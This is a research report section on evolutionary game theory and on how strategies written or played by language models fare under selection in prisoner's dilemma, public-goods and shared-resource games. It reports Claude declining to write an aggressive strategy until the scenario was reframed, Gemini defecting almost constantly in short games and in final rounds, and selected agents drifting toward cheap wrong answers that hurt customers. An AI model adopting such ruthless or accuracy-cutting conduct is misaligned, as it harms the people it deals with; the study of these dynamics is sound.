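Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, worked through a related strategy that holds any opponent to exactly 2 points a round. They matched it with Pavlov, a strategy that repeats its last move after a payoff of 3 or 5 and switches after a payoff of 0 or 1. The coercive strategy earns 2.45 against Pavlov's 2, so it wins every match. But it also holds its own copies to 2, whereas two Pavlov players earn 3. If coercive players make up a share *z* of the population, the averages are

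coercive: 2z + 2.45(1 − z)

Pavlov: 2z + 3(1 − z)

Pavlov earns more than the coercive strategy at every value of *z* below 1. In Adami and Hintze's simulations, Pavlov drove the coercive strategy extinct even when that strategy started with 90% of the population.

*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) concludes that extortion cannot be the outcome of evolution but can help cooperation begin. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen, 2013) explains how. In a population of players who always defect, an occasional cooperator loses points. An extortioner earns 1 point a round like everyone else, so extortioners can become common by luck. Once they are common, a player who gives in to them scores more than they score against each other, and more cooperative strategies take over. When the researchers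 removed strategies close to extortion from their simulations, average payoffs fell at every population size they tried. In large populations, cooperation almost never began without extortioners.

The strategies that do best in the long run are close to the opposite of extortion. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied generous strategies, which enforce the relation

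3 − opponent's payoff = χ × (3 − own payoff)

where 3 stands for the payoff from mutual cooperation and χ is between 0 and 1. If something goes wrong and cooperation breaks down, the generous player loses more than its opponent does. It never wins a match. With χ = 2/3, for example, an opponent whose defections cost it 0.2 points a round costs the generous player 0.3.

Stewart and Plotkin proved that when payoffs have only a weak effect on who copies whom, no strategy has a selective advantage against such players in a population of N, provided that

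χ ≥ (N + 1) ÷ (2N − 1)

In a large population, χ must therefore be at least about a half, so generosity is safe as long as the generous player loses no more than about twice as much as its opponent. In their simulations of 100 players, populations that started out extortionate became generous. When they let mutants play any strategy with a one-round memory, large populations spent over 100 times longer near the safe generous strategies than expected by chance.

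These results apply to populations whose players copy whoever earns more in total. They support Hendrycks's critics on one point, that dominating every rival is not enough to make a strategy spread. But in the simulations every player has many partners and plays many rounds with each, and extortion does better without those conditions.

### Where extortion can persist

In a population of two, success depends only on outscoring the other player, because neither plays anyone else. A coercive player facing one Pavlov player earns 2.45 against 2, so it is more likely to be copied. With a second Pavlov player in the population, the Pavlov players average 2.5, more than the coercive player's 2.45, because they also play each other. Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen likewise found that populations of two moved towards the lowest payoffs and that cooperation was more common in larger populations.

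This makes very small markets worrying. When two vending-machine agents compete and the owner keeps the winner, the contest rewards relative payoff. Some strategies may survive even there. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* describes one called CAPRI, which bases each move on the previous three rounds and resists replacement in populations of any size.

Extortion also does better when extortioners don't play each other. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund found that its prospects improve significantly if the two players in a match come from separate populations, such as host animals and the microbes living in them. Buyers and suppliers are also separate populations. An extortionate buying agent could spread to every buyer without ever facing another buyer, so the penalty that stops extortion at 4/9 of a mixed population would not apply.

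Recognition has a similar effect. Adami and Hintze considered a coercive strategy that cooperates with its own kind and coerces everyone else. It earns 3 from its copies instead of 2, and once it exceeds 20% of the population, it can drive out players who always defect. They expect this advantage to be short-lived, because other players can evolve to imitate the signal that the strategy uses to recognize its copies. *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2018) found that strategies trained to survive in a Moran process sometimes developed such signals by themselves, as a "handshake" of opening moves. The handshakes were most useful for resisting invaders. The strategies best at invading had been trained to maximize their total payoff.

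Whether extortion survives also depends on how players change strategy. In *Defection and extortion as unexpected catalysts of unconditional cooperation in structured populations*, Szolnoki and Perc (2014) put players on a network where they dealt only with their neighbors. When players imitated each other, extortion always died out. It could survive alongside four other strategies under myopic updating, in which a player considers how a different strategy would do in its own position instead of copying a neighbor. An extortioner surrounded by cooperators does well, but any neighbor that copied it would then have an extortioner next door.

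### Noise and forgiveness

So far, every player has carried out its intended moves, but mistakes, or noise, are a serious problem for tit-for-tat. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident. The other retaliates in the next round, while the first goes back to cooperating. The first then retaliates in turn, and the two keep taking turns defecting. Each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Among AI agents, a payment that failed for technical reasons could have the same effect if the supplier mistook it for a refusal to pay.

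A second mistake during such a feud may end it or turn it into mutual defection, which earns each program 1 point per round. Something similar happened when JOSS played tit-for-tat, although JOSS's defections were deliberate. The first, in round 6, led to alternating defections. Another, in round 25, left both programs defecting for the remaining 175 rounds.

If mistakes are rare but the match is long enough to contain many of them, two tit-for-tat players spend a quarter of their time cooperating, half alternating and a quarter in mutual defection. Their average payoff is

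¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25

Two players who chose each move by coin toss would score equally well. Making mistakes rarer doesn't raise scores in a long enough match, because each feud then lasts longer before another mistake interrupts it.

One remedy is to forgive some defections. Generous tit-for-tat cooperates after an opponent cooperates, and sometimes cooperates after a defection. If both players forgive one defection in three, an accidental defection leads to two retaliations on average before cooperation resumes. Two Pavlov players can also recover from an accidental defection. The player who defected earns 5 and so defects again, while the victim earns 0 and so switches to defection. Both then earn 1 and switch back to cooperation. But Pavlov does badly against a player who always defects, because it returns to cooperation every other round and is exploited each time.

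Forgiveness has to stop somewhere. Against a player who forgives a fraction *g* of defections, an opponent who alternates between defecting and cooperating earns 5 in one round and 3g on average in the next. Over a long match this beats steady cooperation if

(5 + 3g) ÷ 2 > 3

which means if *g* is above one third. Predictable forgiveness is also easy to exploit. A strategy called tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won Axelrod's first tournament. Someone entered it in the second, where it came 24th, partly because TESTER never defected twice in a row and so never provoked it.

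Noise can also favor somewhat less cooperative strategies. When Knight and colleagues reran Axelrod's second tournament with a 1% chance that each move would flip, the average cooperation rate fell from 75% to 65%. Tit-for-tat, which cooperated 70% of the time, lost first place to a program that cooperated 61% of the time. Borufsen's program, which has rules for breaking out of both alternating and mutual defection, came tenth, ahead of tit-for-tat. The comparison is a little unfair to the original entrants, many of whom would probably have made their programs more forgiving if Axelrod had told them to expect mistakes.

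## Strategies written by language models and selected in two-player games

Most of the people who wrote programs for Axelrod's tournaments wanted to win. Language models can write such programs too, and an operator can tell the models what attitude to take. Willis and colleagues used such instructions to test whether aggressive strategies written by language models would take over a population. Later studies repeated the test with newer models or let the models choose every move themselves.

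### From a prompt to a population

Willis and colleagues prompted two models, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in ordinary language. ChatGPT-4o then turned each description into a short Python program that chooses each move from the history of the match. The researchers checked the programs, repaired or replaced the broken ones, and collected 25 per attitude for each model.

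The researchers also tried three kinds of prompt. The basic prompt describes the game openly. The disguised prompt presents a situation with the same structure, such as a trade negotiation, and only afterwards asks the model to adapt its plan to the game. The self-critique prompt asks the model to list the weaknesses of a strategy it has already written and then rewrite it. The disguise didn't hide much, since both models still tended to use ideas from game theory. But when the disguised scenario was about academics who could share or hide their findings, Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy. It stopped refusing when the researchers changed the setting to commercial engineering.

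Most cooperative and neutral strategies open with cooperation and then play roughly like tit-for-tat. Aggressive ones usually open with defection.

Twelve agents then enter the Moran process, in which agents with higher payoffs are more likely to be copied. Each agent has an attitude, and before every 1,000-round match it randomly draws one of the 25 programs for that attitude. Selection therefore acts on attitudes, and the results measure how well a typical aggressive strategy does. A single very effective aggressive program could not take over, because an agent that did well with it would probably draw a different one for its next match.

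### Why aggression usually lost

Willis and colleagues ran each combination of model and prompt with four or eight aggressive agents out of twelve at the start, and with and without noise, which gives 24 takeover rates for aggression. Only one is above its neutral benchmark. With noise, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's self-critiqued aggressive strategies took over in 37% of runs, against a benchmark of 33%. The sampling error with 100 runs is about five points, so the difference could easily be luck.

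The payoffs explain most of this. With the basic prompt, ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies averaged 1.81 points a round against each other, 2.09 against cooperative strategies and 2.26 against neutral ones. In a population with four agents of each attitude, an aggressive agent has three aggressive opponents and four of each other kind, so the averages from its eleven matches add up to

3 × 1.81 + 4 × 2.09 + 4 × 2.26 = 22.83

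A cooperative agent earns 1.55 against aggressive agents and about 3 against everyone else, which gives

4 × 1.55 + 3 × 3.00 + 4 × 2.99 = 27.16

The aggressive agents earn 16% less and tend to die out. But if eight of the twelve agents are aggressive, an aggressive agent earns a total of 21.37, a cooperative one 21.38 and a neutral one 21.37. Selection initially favors none of the three types, which fits the takeover rate of 66%, close to the 67% benchmark. With nine aggressive agents, the aggressive ones earn more than the cooperative ones.

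So these aggressive strategies could stay dominant in a population but were bad at invading a cooperative one. Cooperators did poorly when most of their opponents were aggressive, just as tit-for-tat does when there are too few other tit-for-tat players. Self-critique removed this tipping point for ChatGPT-4o. Its cooperative strategies then scored 2.53 against aggressive ones, which scored only 2.20 against each other, so cooperators did better whatever the mix of opponents.

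### Newer models, with and without noise

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini. The set-up was the same, except that each condition had 500 runs instead of 100 and each company's own model turned its strategies into code. The table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over.

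| Model and prompt | 4 of 12 aggressive, no noise | 4 of 12, noise | 8 of 12, no noise | 8 of 12, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Neutral benchmark* | *33%* | *33%* | *67%* | *67%* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, basic | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, disguised | 5% | 28% | 32% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, self-critique | 23% | 29% | 59% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, basic | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
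| Gemini 2.5 Flash, disguised | 24% | 40% | 65% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, self-critique | 21% | 36% | 56% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, basic | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, disguised | 19% | 36% | 60% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, self-critique | 27% | 32% | 62% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, basic | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, disguised | 12% | 31% | 46% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, self-critique | 4% | 25% | 28% | 60% |

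Without noise, aggression never beats chance. With noise it does so for three of the twelve combinations, all of them from Gemini models, and they are the same three at both starting mixes. (Zúñiga Bolívar's text counts only two above 67%, leaving out the 70% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.)

The sampling error is about 2.2 points, so a rate within about four points of its benchmark may differ from it only by chance. This applies to both results for Gemini 3.1 Pro and to the 36% for Gemini 2.5 Flash with self-critique. The clear cases are Gemini 2.5 Flash with the disguised prompt, at both starting mixes, and with self-critique when eight agents start out aggressive. The same combinations rank highest at both mixes, which is some reassurance. But both mixes use the same strategies, so if Gemini wrote an unusually good batch of aggressive programs by chance, the effect would appear in both. Checking for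 this would require a new batch from the model, because more runs would reuse the same programs.

When the attitudes started in equal numbers, noise raised aggressive takeovers in every row. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise hides aggression, because an agent can no longer be sure that a defection was deliberate. Their payoffs for Claude 3.5 Sonnet point to a simpler explanation, that noise removes much of cooperation's advantage. With the basic prompt and four agents of each attitude, noise lowered a cooperative agent's total from 26.5 to 20.6, because cooperative strategies kept punishing each other for accidents, as tit-for-tat players do. An aggressive agent's total rose only from 16.1 to 16.7, yet aggressive takeovers rose from 4% to 15%.

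These experiments use heavy noise. If each player's move has a 10% chance of flipping, about one round in five contains at least one error. Zúñiga Bolívar also had the models write separate strategies for the noisy games, so part of the change may come from different programs rather than the errors.

For *Not a Monolith*, Zúñiga Bolívar ran the same test on DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1, with GPT-5.4 Mini writing the code for all of them. Aggression did better this time. With noise, it beat chance in seven of the twelve combinations of model and prompt from an equal start, and in six of twelve from an aggressive majority. DeepSeek's aggressive strategies beat chance with every prompt from both starts, and Kimi's never did. Without noise, the only rate above its benchmark was 70% for GLM with the disguised prompt, which could again be luck.

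The aggressive strategies Qwen wrote from the basic prompt never cooperated with anyone. Without noise, they earned 1 point a round against every attitude and took over in 1% of runs from an equal start, but with noise they took over in 44%. An operator who tested them in a simulation without noise would have concluded that their aggression was harmless.

### Why self-critique helped aggressive strategies

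In runs without noise and with an equal starting mix, Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies took over 2% of the time with the basic prompt and 23% with self-critique. When aggressive strategies started in the majority, self-critique raised the rate from 12% to 59%. The rate also rose with self-critique for both Gemini models.

Willis and colleagues found that when ChatGPT-4o criticized and revised its own aggressive strategies, they scored higher because they cooperated more, not because they exploited opponents better. Against cooperative opponents, the strategies' scores rose from 2.09 to 2.57 points a round. Their opponents' scores rose even more, from 1.55 to 2.53.

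The same happened with Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| | Basic prompt | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive against aggressive | 1.00 | 2.43 |
| Aggressive against cooperative | 1.89 | 2.82 |
| Cooperative against aggressive | 1.89 | 2.77 |
| Aggressive agent's total, equal start | 18.0 | 29.3 |
| Cooperative agent's total, equal start | 28.5 | 31.8 |

With the basic prompt, Claude's aggressive strategies gained nothing from their aggression, not even an advantage over their cooperative opponents, since both earned 1.89 points a round. Aggressive agents earned 63% of what cooperative ones did. Self-critique raised this to 92%, so it's not surprising that they took over more often. But the revised aggressive strategies were also much less aggressive, and the gap between how often cooperative and aggressive strategies cooperated shrank from 56 percentage points to 16. A population made up entirely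 of the revised aggressive strategies would earn 2.43 points a round, not far below the 3 points for full cooperation.

Willis and colleagues call the smaller gap potentially dangerous because it makes aggressive strategies more viable. That is true of strategies labelled "aggressive", but it is less clear whether this is bad for the other agents, since they also earned more than before. These figures mostly show that a strategy has to become less ruthless to compete.

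GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies changed much less. After self-critique, they still earned only 1.07 against each other and 1.43 against cooperative strategies, because they mostly kept defecting. Their takeover rate rose from 2% to 4%, while the cooperative strategies' rate rose from 53% to 70%, the highest for cooperation in Zúñiga Bolívar's results.

### Models that choose every move

In the experiments described so far, the language models wrote their strategies before the first match. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) instead had models choose and explain each move, which produced about 32,000 decisions over seven tournaments. They did not assign attitudes to the models. The prompt gave the rules, the match history and the chance that the match would end after each round, and told the model to maximize its total score.

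Six of the tournaments started with 24 agents, two copies each of ten classic strategies, a Google model and an OpenAI model. The classic strategies included tit-for-tat and a "Bayesian" program that guesses which strategy its opponent is playing and responds accordingly. The seventh tournament had four copies each of Gemini, an OpenAI model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, the Bayesian program and a program that moved at random. After each phase of a tournament, Payne and Alloui-Cros changed the number of copies by the rule

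new copies = old copies × (strategy's points per move ÷ average over all strategies)²

Squaring speeds up selection. They then rounded the result to a whole number and adjusted the total back to its original size. By the fifth and last phase, the populations were as follows:

| Tournament | Chance of ending each round | Gemini: copies (cooperation rate) | OpenAI: copies (cooperation rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
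| Older models | 10% | 2 (63%) | 2 (81%) |
| Older models | 25% | 2 (47%) | 2 (80%) |
| Newer models | 10% | 2 (85%) | 3 (88%) |
| Newer models | 25% | 2 (77%) | 2 (87%) |
| Newer models | 75% | 16 (2%) | 0 (96%) |
| Newer models, random player reintroduced | 10% | 3 (84%) | 2 (87%) |
| Three companies' models, starting from 4 each | 10% | 6 (93%) | 3 (96%) |

The "newer" models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, are now old and were small even then.

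Ruthlessness clearly succeeded and spread in the tournament where each match had a 75% chance of ending after every round. Gemini defected in nearly every round, while GPT-4o mini cooperated even more than in the longer games. GPT-4o mini, tit-for-tat and generous tit-for-tat were all extinct by the third phase. Only Gemini and a version of tit-for-tat that opens with defection were left at the end.

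This fits the theory of repeated games. With these payoffs, tit-for-tat can resist invasion by every other strategy only if the chance of another round is at least two-thirds. That chance was 90% or 75% in the other tournaments and 25% in this one. At 25%, a player who always defects against tit-for-tat can expect 5.33 points per match, compared with 4 for one who always cooperates.

GPT-4o mini mentioned how long the match was likely to last, at least sometimes. In one explanation it cited the 75% chance of the game ending, then chose to cooperate to build trust. Gemini mentioned the likely length more often and acted on it. In the sample that Payne and Alloui-Cros analyzed, Gemini cooperated only once in this tournament after mentioning the likely length, and that time it had wrongly calculated that the match would last four rounds on average instead of 1.33.

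Gemini ended the tournament with 16 copies and had wiped out GPT-4o mini, but an owner comparing their average scores would hardly have guessed it. Over the whole tournament, Gemini averaged 2.21 points a move and GPT-4o mini 2.17. The averages were close because GPT-4o mini played only in the first two phases, when there were still plenty of cooperators to earn points with. Gemini's average also includes the later phases, when it mostly met other defectors and got 1 point a round.

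The remaining tournaments are weaker evidence about selection than they seem. When a strategy has two copies, rounding hides any score between about 13% below average and 12% above it. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe the 25% condition as a stable equilibrium because the population of newer models didn't change at all, but rounding alone may explain this. They also ran each tournament only once.

In the contest between three companies' models, Claude was the most forgiving but still finished with five copies, compared with six for Gemini and three for the OpenAI model. Claude cooperated 63% of the time right after an opponent had exploited it, compared with 47% for the OpenAI model and 9% for Gemini. Forgiveness did it little harm here because nearly all the agents were cooperating. I'm not inclined to read a ranking into the final counts, because the program kept the population at 20 by removing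 surplus agents from whichever strategy had scored lowest.

In a single phase, the OpenAI model dropped from five copies to three, while Claude, Gemini and the Bayesian program gained one each. If the OpenAI model had scored slightly lower, all the agents that the program removed could have been its copies.

### What the results depend on

Willis and Zúñiga Bolívar set the share of aggressive agents in advance, at a third or two thirds, so their results show what happens to aggression once it is present, but not how often it would arise. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) tested models without assigning them an attitude. They described the game neutrally, with options called L and R, and asked each model 50 times what it would do in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round. All five models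 produced broadly cooperative strategies. Four always cooperated in the first round, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 41 times out of 50.

When Pal and colleagues added the sentence "Try to get more points than the other agent", four of the five models switched to always defecting, and the fifth, Llama 3.3, defected after any failure to cooperate. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro also defected almost constantly when told to "Maximize your own number of points", even though this goal doesn't require beating the other agent. Payne and Alloui-Cros also told their models to maximize their score, but those models mostly cooperated in long games. The difference may be that Pal and colleagues showed the models only the previous round and told them not to explain their choice.

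If many owners add a sentence like this to their agents' prompts, ruthlessness could become common without selection. Selection would then determine how long ruthlessness stayed common, as owners found out whether their agents were making money.

The Moran process copies each attitude unchanged, whereas real owners would keep editing their agents' prompts. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* describes 50 GPT-4o agents whose strategies, written as prompts, mutated over 100 generations. Cooperation persisted, but its stability depended heavily on which agents were connected to each other.

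Selection on prompts can also spread bad conduct that nobody asked for. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 sell answers to arithmetic problems. The copies differed only in their prompts, and altered versions of the most profitable agents' prompts replaced those of agents that went bankrupt. In a market that charged agents for the length of their output and did not penalize mistakes, accuracy fell from 37% to 10% in 25 rounds. When the researchers replaced agents at random instead, accuracy rose, if anything, so rewriting the prompts did not by itself cause the drop. Short answers spread because agents were charged less for them, and customers were worse off. Giving wrong answers here isn't ruthless in the sense used in this report, since the agents weren't deceiving anyone on purpose and did not know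 how the market paid them.

The differences between companies' models are also unlikely to last. Payne and Alloui-Cros found Gemini ruthless and OpenAI's models trusting. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models. Cooperation fell from 50.3% in OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3% in Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash. An owner who upgrades to a new version may therefore accidentally replace a cooperative agent with a ruthless one. A model with a high average cooperation rate can also be ruthless in some rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in most rounds of a ten-round game but always defected in the last, when its partner could no longer retaliate.

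All these games favored cooperation in two ways that a real market may not. The population was tiny, so each agent met every other one, and a victim always knew who had defected and could punish that agent alone. The 1,000-round matches also gave the victim plenty of time to retaliate. A supplier that receives one false claim from one of a thousand buying agents may never find out, and may never deal with that agent again. When many agents share one resource, a player who retaliates by no longer cooperating also hurts the agents who did cooperate. Willis, Zhao and Leibo (2026) found that in larger groups, copying successful players led to populations dominated by selfish strategies.

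## Copying the most successful agents in large groups

An owner who copies whichever agent is doing best may end up copying one that has made itself poorer. *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* (Schaffer, 1989) describes how this can happen among firms that are big enough to affect the price. Such a firm may lower its own profit in a way that lowers its competitors' profits more. It is then less likely to survive than if it had maximized profit, but more likely to survive than its competitors. Economists' conjecture that maximizing profit is more or less what a firm needs to do to survive can therefore fail in these markets.

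Take two firms that sell the same product. The price is 140 minus their total output, and each unit costs 20 to make.

| Firm A makes | Firm B makes | Price | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 60 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 60 | 40 | 40 | 1,200 | 800 |
| 60 | 60 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 60 | 40 | 800 | 1,200 |

When both firms make 40 units, neither can earn more by changing only its own output. If A makes 60, its profit falls by 400, but B's falls by 800. A now earns more than B, so if B copies the top earner, it will also make 60 and both will earn nothing. If A then cut back to 40, it would earn 800, but B would earn 1,200, so A would seem to have made a mistake. Both firms sell at the same price, so as long as the price is above cost, whichever sells more earns more.

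Vega-Redondo (1997), in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, proved a general version of this for any number of identical firms. In each round, firms usually copy whichever firm earned the most in the previous round, but occasionally choose an output at random. The rarer these random choices are, the closer the firms come to always producing the output at which price equals cost and nobody makes a profit. Schipper (2001), in *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, notes that one firm randomly switching to this output is enough to make the others follow, but they don't copy a single firm that switches away from it.

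Producing more isn't ruthless in the sense used in this report, and customers gain when the price falls from 60 to 20. But Schipper proved that the result also holds in other games, including one where people draw on a shared resource and there are no customers to benefit from the overuse.

### Whom an agent copies

Only firms that compare the aggressive firm with its victim copy it. A firm in another town with the same kind of market would see that making 60 units earned 1,200 in one place and making 40 earned 1,600 in another, and would choose 40. Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler (2003), in *Imitation*, showed that this difference in whom firms copy explains why theories of copying had made such different predictions. In their models, copying one's own opponents leads to very competitive outcomes, while copying people who face the same problem against other opponents leads to the ordinary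 equilibrium, which is 40 units each in the example above.

They tested this with 162 people, who chose outputs in groups of three for 60 rounds without knowing how their earnings depended on their choices. In the game, the equilibrium was 30 units each, and profits fell to zero at 40 units each. People who saw the choices and earnings of their own competitors made 33.0 units on average. Those who saw only the choices and earnings of people in the same position in other groups made 30.3. The difference is statistically significant but much smaller than the theory predicts.

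An owner who keeps the most successful agent rewards hurting the others if the agents competed in one market, but not if each ran a separate business.

### Hundreds of agents in three games

Agents that never meet can still compete for a shared resource. In 2025, programs collecting training data for language models sent so many requests to some small code-hosting websites that the sites went down. Willis, Zhao and colleagues cite this case in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) as a reason to study groups larger than the pairs used in most earlier experiments. They used three games, each lasting 20 rounds.

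In the public goods game, each player has one unit per round and either keeps it or contributes it. The program doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all players, including those who contributed nothing. Everyone gets 2 units if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. In the collective-risk game, a player again keeps or gives up one unit, but everyone receives 2 extra units if at least half the group contributes. The group's total payoff is highest when exactly half of its members contribute.

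In the third game, players share a common resource, such as a forest. A greedy player takes twice as much as a restrained one. If everyone is restrained, the stock grows back completely after each round, and each player ends up with 40 units. If everyone is greedy in the first round, each gets 4 units and nothing is left for the other 19 rounds.

As in the two-player experiments, language models described each strategy in words, then wrote it as code. The prompt asked for a strategy that was, for example, "altruistic" or "prosocial", or else "opportunistic" or "selfish". Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each produced 512 prosocial and 512 selfish strategies per game, 9,216 in all.

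Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. In every generation, the program put users into random groups of 4, or 64 in a separate experiment, until everyone had played four games. Each user might then copy another random user's model and attitude, with the probability set by the Fermi rule with β = 1. Since earnings were scaled to run from 0 to 1, even the largest possible difference in earnings gave only a 73% chance of switching to the better earner's choice. Each user's model and attitude also had a 0.25% chance of changing at random. The researchers ran the simulation 100 times for each game and group size, with 2,000 generations per run, and the table gives averages over the last 100 generations. Welfare is the group's total earnings on a scale from the lowest possible total (0%) to the highest (100%).

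| | Prosocial users, groups of 4 | Prosocial users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

The random changes favor neither attitude, so without selection about half the users would be prosocial. In groups of 64, selection clearly favored selfishness in all three games, and little remained of the gains from cooperation. In the public goods game, the average player in a large group got 1.04 units a round, hardly more than if nobody had ever contributed. Welfare in the collective-risk game was 23%, slightly below the 24% that the payoff rules give when nobody in a group of 64 contributes. That baseline is above zero because the worst outcome is for 31 players to contribute and just miss the threshold.

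Selection also favored the least cooperative of the selfish strategies. GPT-5.4 Mini's selfish strategies ended up with 65% of users in the large public goods groups and 80% in the large collective-risk groups, though a public goods group made up entirely of them earned close to the minimum. Gemini's selfish strategies more often started by contributing, and groups of them did fairly well even without prosocial members, but they ended up with only 16% of users in the large public goods groups.

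In groups of four, selfishness had a smaller advantage, and prosocial users fell below half in two of the three games. The exception was the common resource game, where Gemini had 84% of the users, split almost equally between its prosocial and selfish strategies (43% and 41%). Selection there mostly favoured one model over the others and hardly distinguished between attitudes. When Willis and colleagues made selection four times as strong, the prosocial share fell to 12% but welfare rose to 94%, because 87% of users had Gemini's selfish strategies, which shared the resource well in small groups. The attitude in a prompt can therefore be a poor guide to how ruthlessly an agent behaves.

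### Why large groups did worse

Players in these games see only how many others cooperated in the last round, not which ones, so they can't retaliate against a particular defector as tit-for-tat does.

Most of the prosocial strategies tolerate some free-riding instead. The most typical one that GPT-5.4 Mini wrote for the public goods game keeps contributing as long as at least half the group contributed in the last round. In a group of 64, 32 of these agents will therefore keep contributing alongside 32 free-riders. Each contributor then gets 1 unit a round, the same as if nobody had contributed, and each free-rider gets 2. In the collective-risk game, the prosocial strategies contribute more than the group needs. The first selfish newcomers don't harm the others, because the group still reaches the threshold without them, but they earn more, so other agents copy them.

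Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection. If half of all users are prosocial, one in sixteen random groups of four will be entirely prosocial, but a random group of 64 will almost never be. Members of an entirely prosocial group can earn so much that prosocial users do well on average, even if selfish users earn more than they do in mixed groups.

I doubt that lucky groupings explain much of this. Suppose that each agent in the public goods game either always contributes or never does. In a group of *n*, a contributor gets back 2/n of its own unit and a free-rider keeps the whole unit, while both receive the same amount from other people's contributions on average. The free-rider's average advantage is

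1 − 2/n

whatever the mix of agents and however unevenly chance distributes them. For contributors to catch up, agents have to respond to each other. A few conditional cooperators can keep each other contributing for 20 rounds, and a selfish agent in one of their places might have ended the cooperation early. When Willis and colleagues had every user play 16 games per generation instead of four, which evens out the luck, the prosocial shares in groups of four hardly changed. They were 40%, 19% and 54%.

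Group size also changes the incentive to contribute, which complicates the comparison. Under the formula, a contributor gets back 0.5 of its unit in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64, so it loses almost twice as much by contributing in the large group. Selfishness might have spread for this reason alone, even if agents could have identified and punished every free-rider. The comparison has a similar problem in the common-resource game, where one greedy player among restrained ones reduces the next round's stock by 16% in a group of four and by 0.8% in a group of 64, according to the game's growth formula.

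Multiplying contributions by 32 in the large group's public goods game would restore the return of 0.5. But if everyone contributed, each player would get 32 units instead of 2, so the group would have far more to gain from cooperating. No version can keep both the return and this payoff the same as the group grows. Comparing the two versions would still help show how much of the effect comes from how much a player loses by contributing. Until someone does this, the experiment supports the claim that selfishness spreads in large groups whose members each have little effect on the outcome. Many real shared resources have groups of users like this, including websites that thousands of programs visit.

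*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) found no credible effect of group size on how close language models came to the best collective outcome, after accounting for differences between games. This result covers only a narrow range of group sizes and concerns how models play, not which models people would copy.

### Agents that hardly adapted to each other

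In the simulation by Willis and colleagues, the models finished their work before the first round. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) instead had five models choose every move in a different collective-risk game, which let them see whether the agents changed their behavior in response to each other.

Six players start with 40 units each and can put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends up below 120, a catastrophe may wipe out everything the players have kept. If the players split the target equally, each contributes 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps all 40 units unless the catastrophe happens. Reaching the target therefore leaves the group better off on average only if the risk of catastrophe is above 50%.

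The agents mostly ignored the risk. Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 each contributed close to an equal share at every risk level above zero. Grok 4.20 usually contributed much more. All but GPT-5.6 Luna contributed even when the risk was zero. In the original experiment, groups of people reached the target in half of their games when the risk was 90% and in none when it was 10%.

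The agents responded to other players, but not in the way that would have earned them the most. Huynh and colleagues put each model with five scripted partners. If the partners never contribute, the target is out of reach, and if they always contribute 4, they reach it by themselves. In both cases a model does best by contributing nothing, but no model did that. With partners who never contributed, the models' average contributions ranged from 8 to 31 of their 40 units. Some of these contributions could have been a sensible way to find out what the partners would do. But Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 each contributed more than 10 units after the target became impossible to reach.

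There was also some free-riding. When its five partners were copies of Grok 4.20, GPT-5.6 Luna held back from early in the game and contributed 10.5 units, about half its usual amount. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also contributed less alongside Grok, but mainly because they stopped once the group had reached the target. So an agent can become less cooperative in response to others' generosity. The experiment showed little sign of one agent's selfishness setting off a chain of retaliation.

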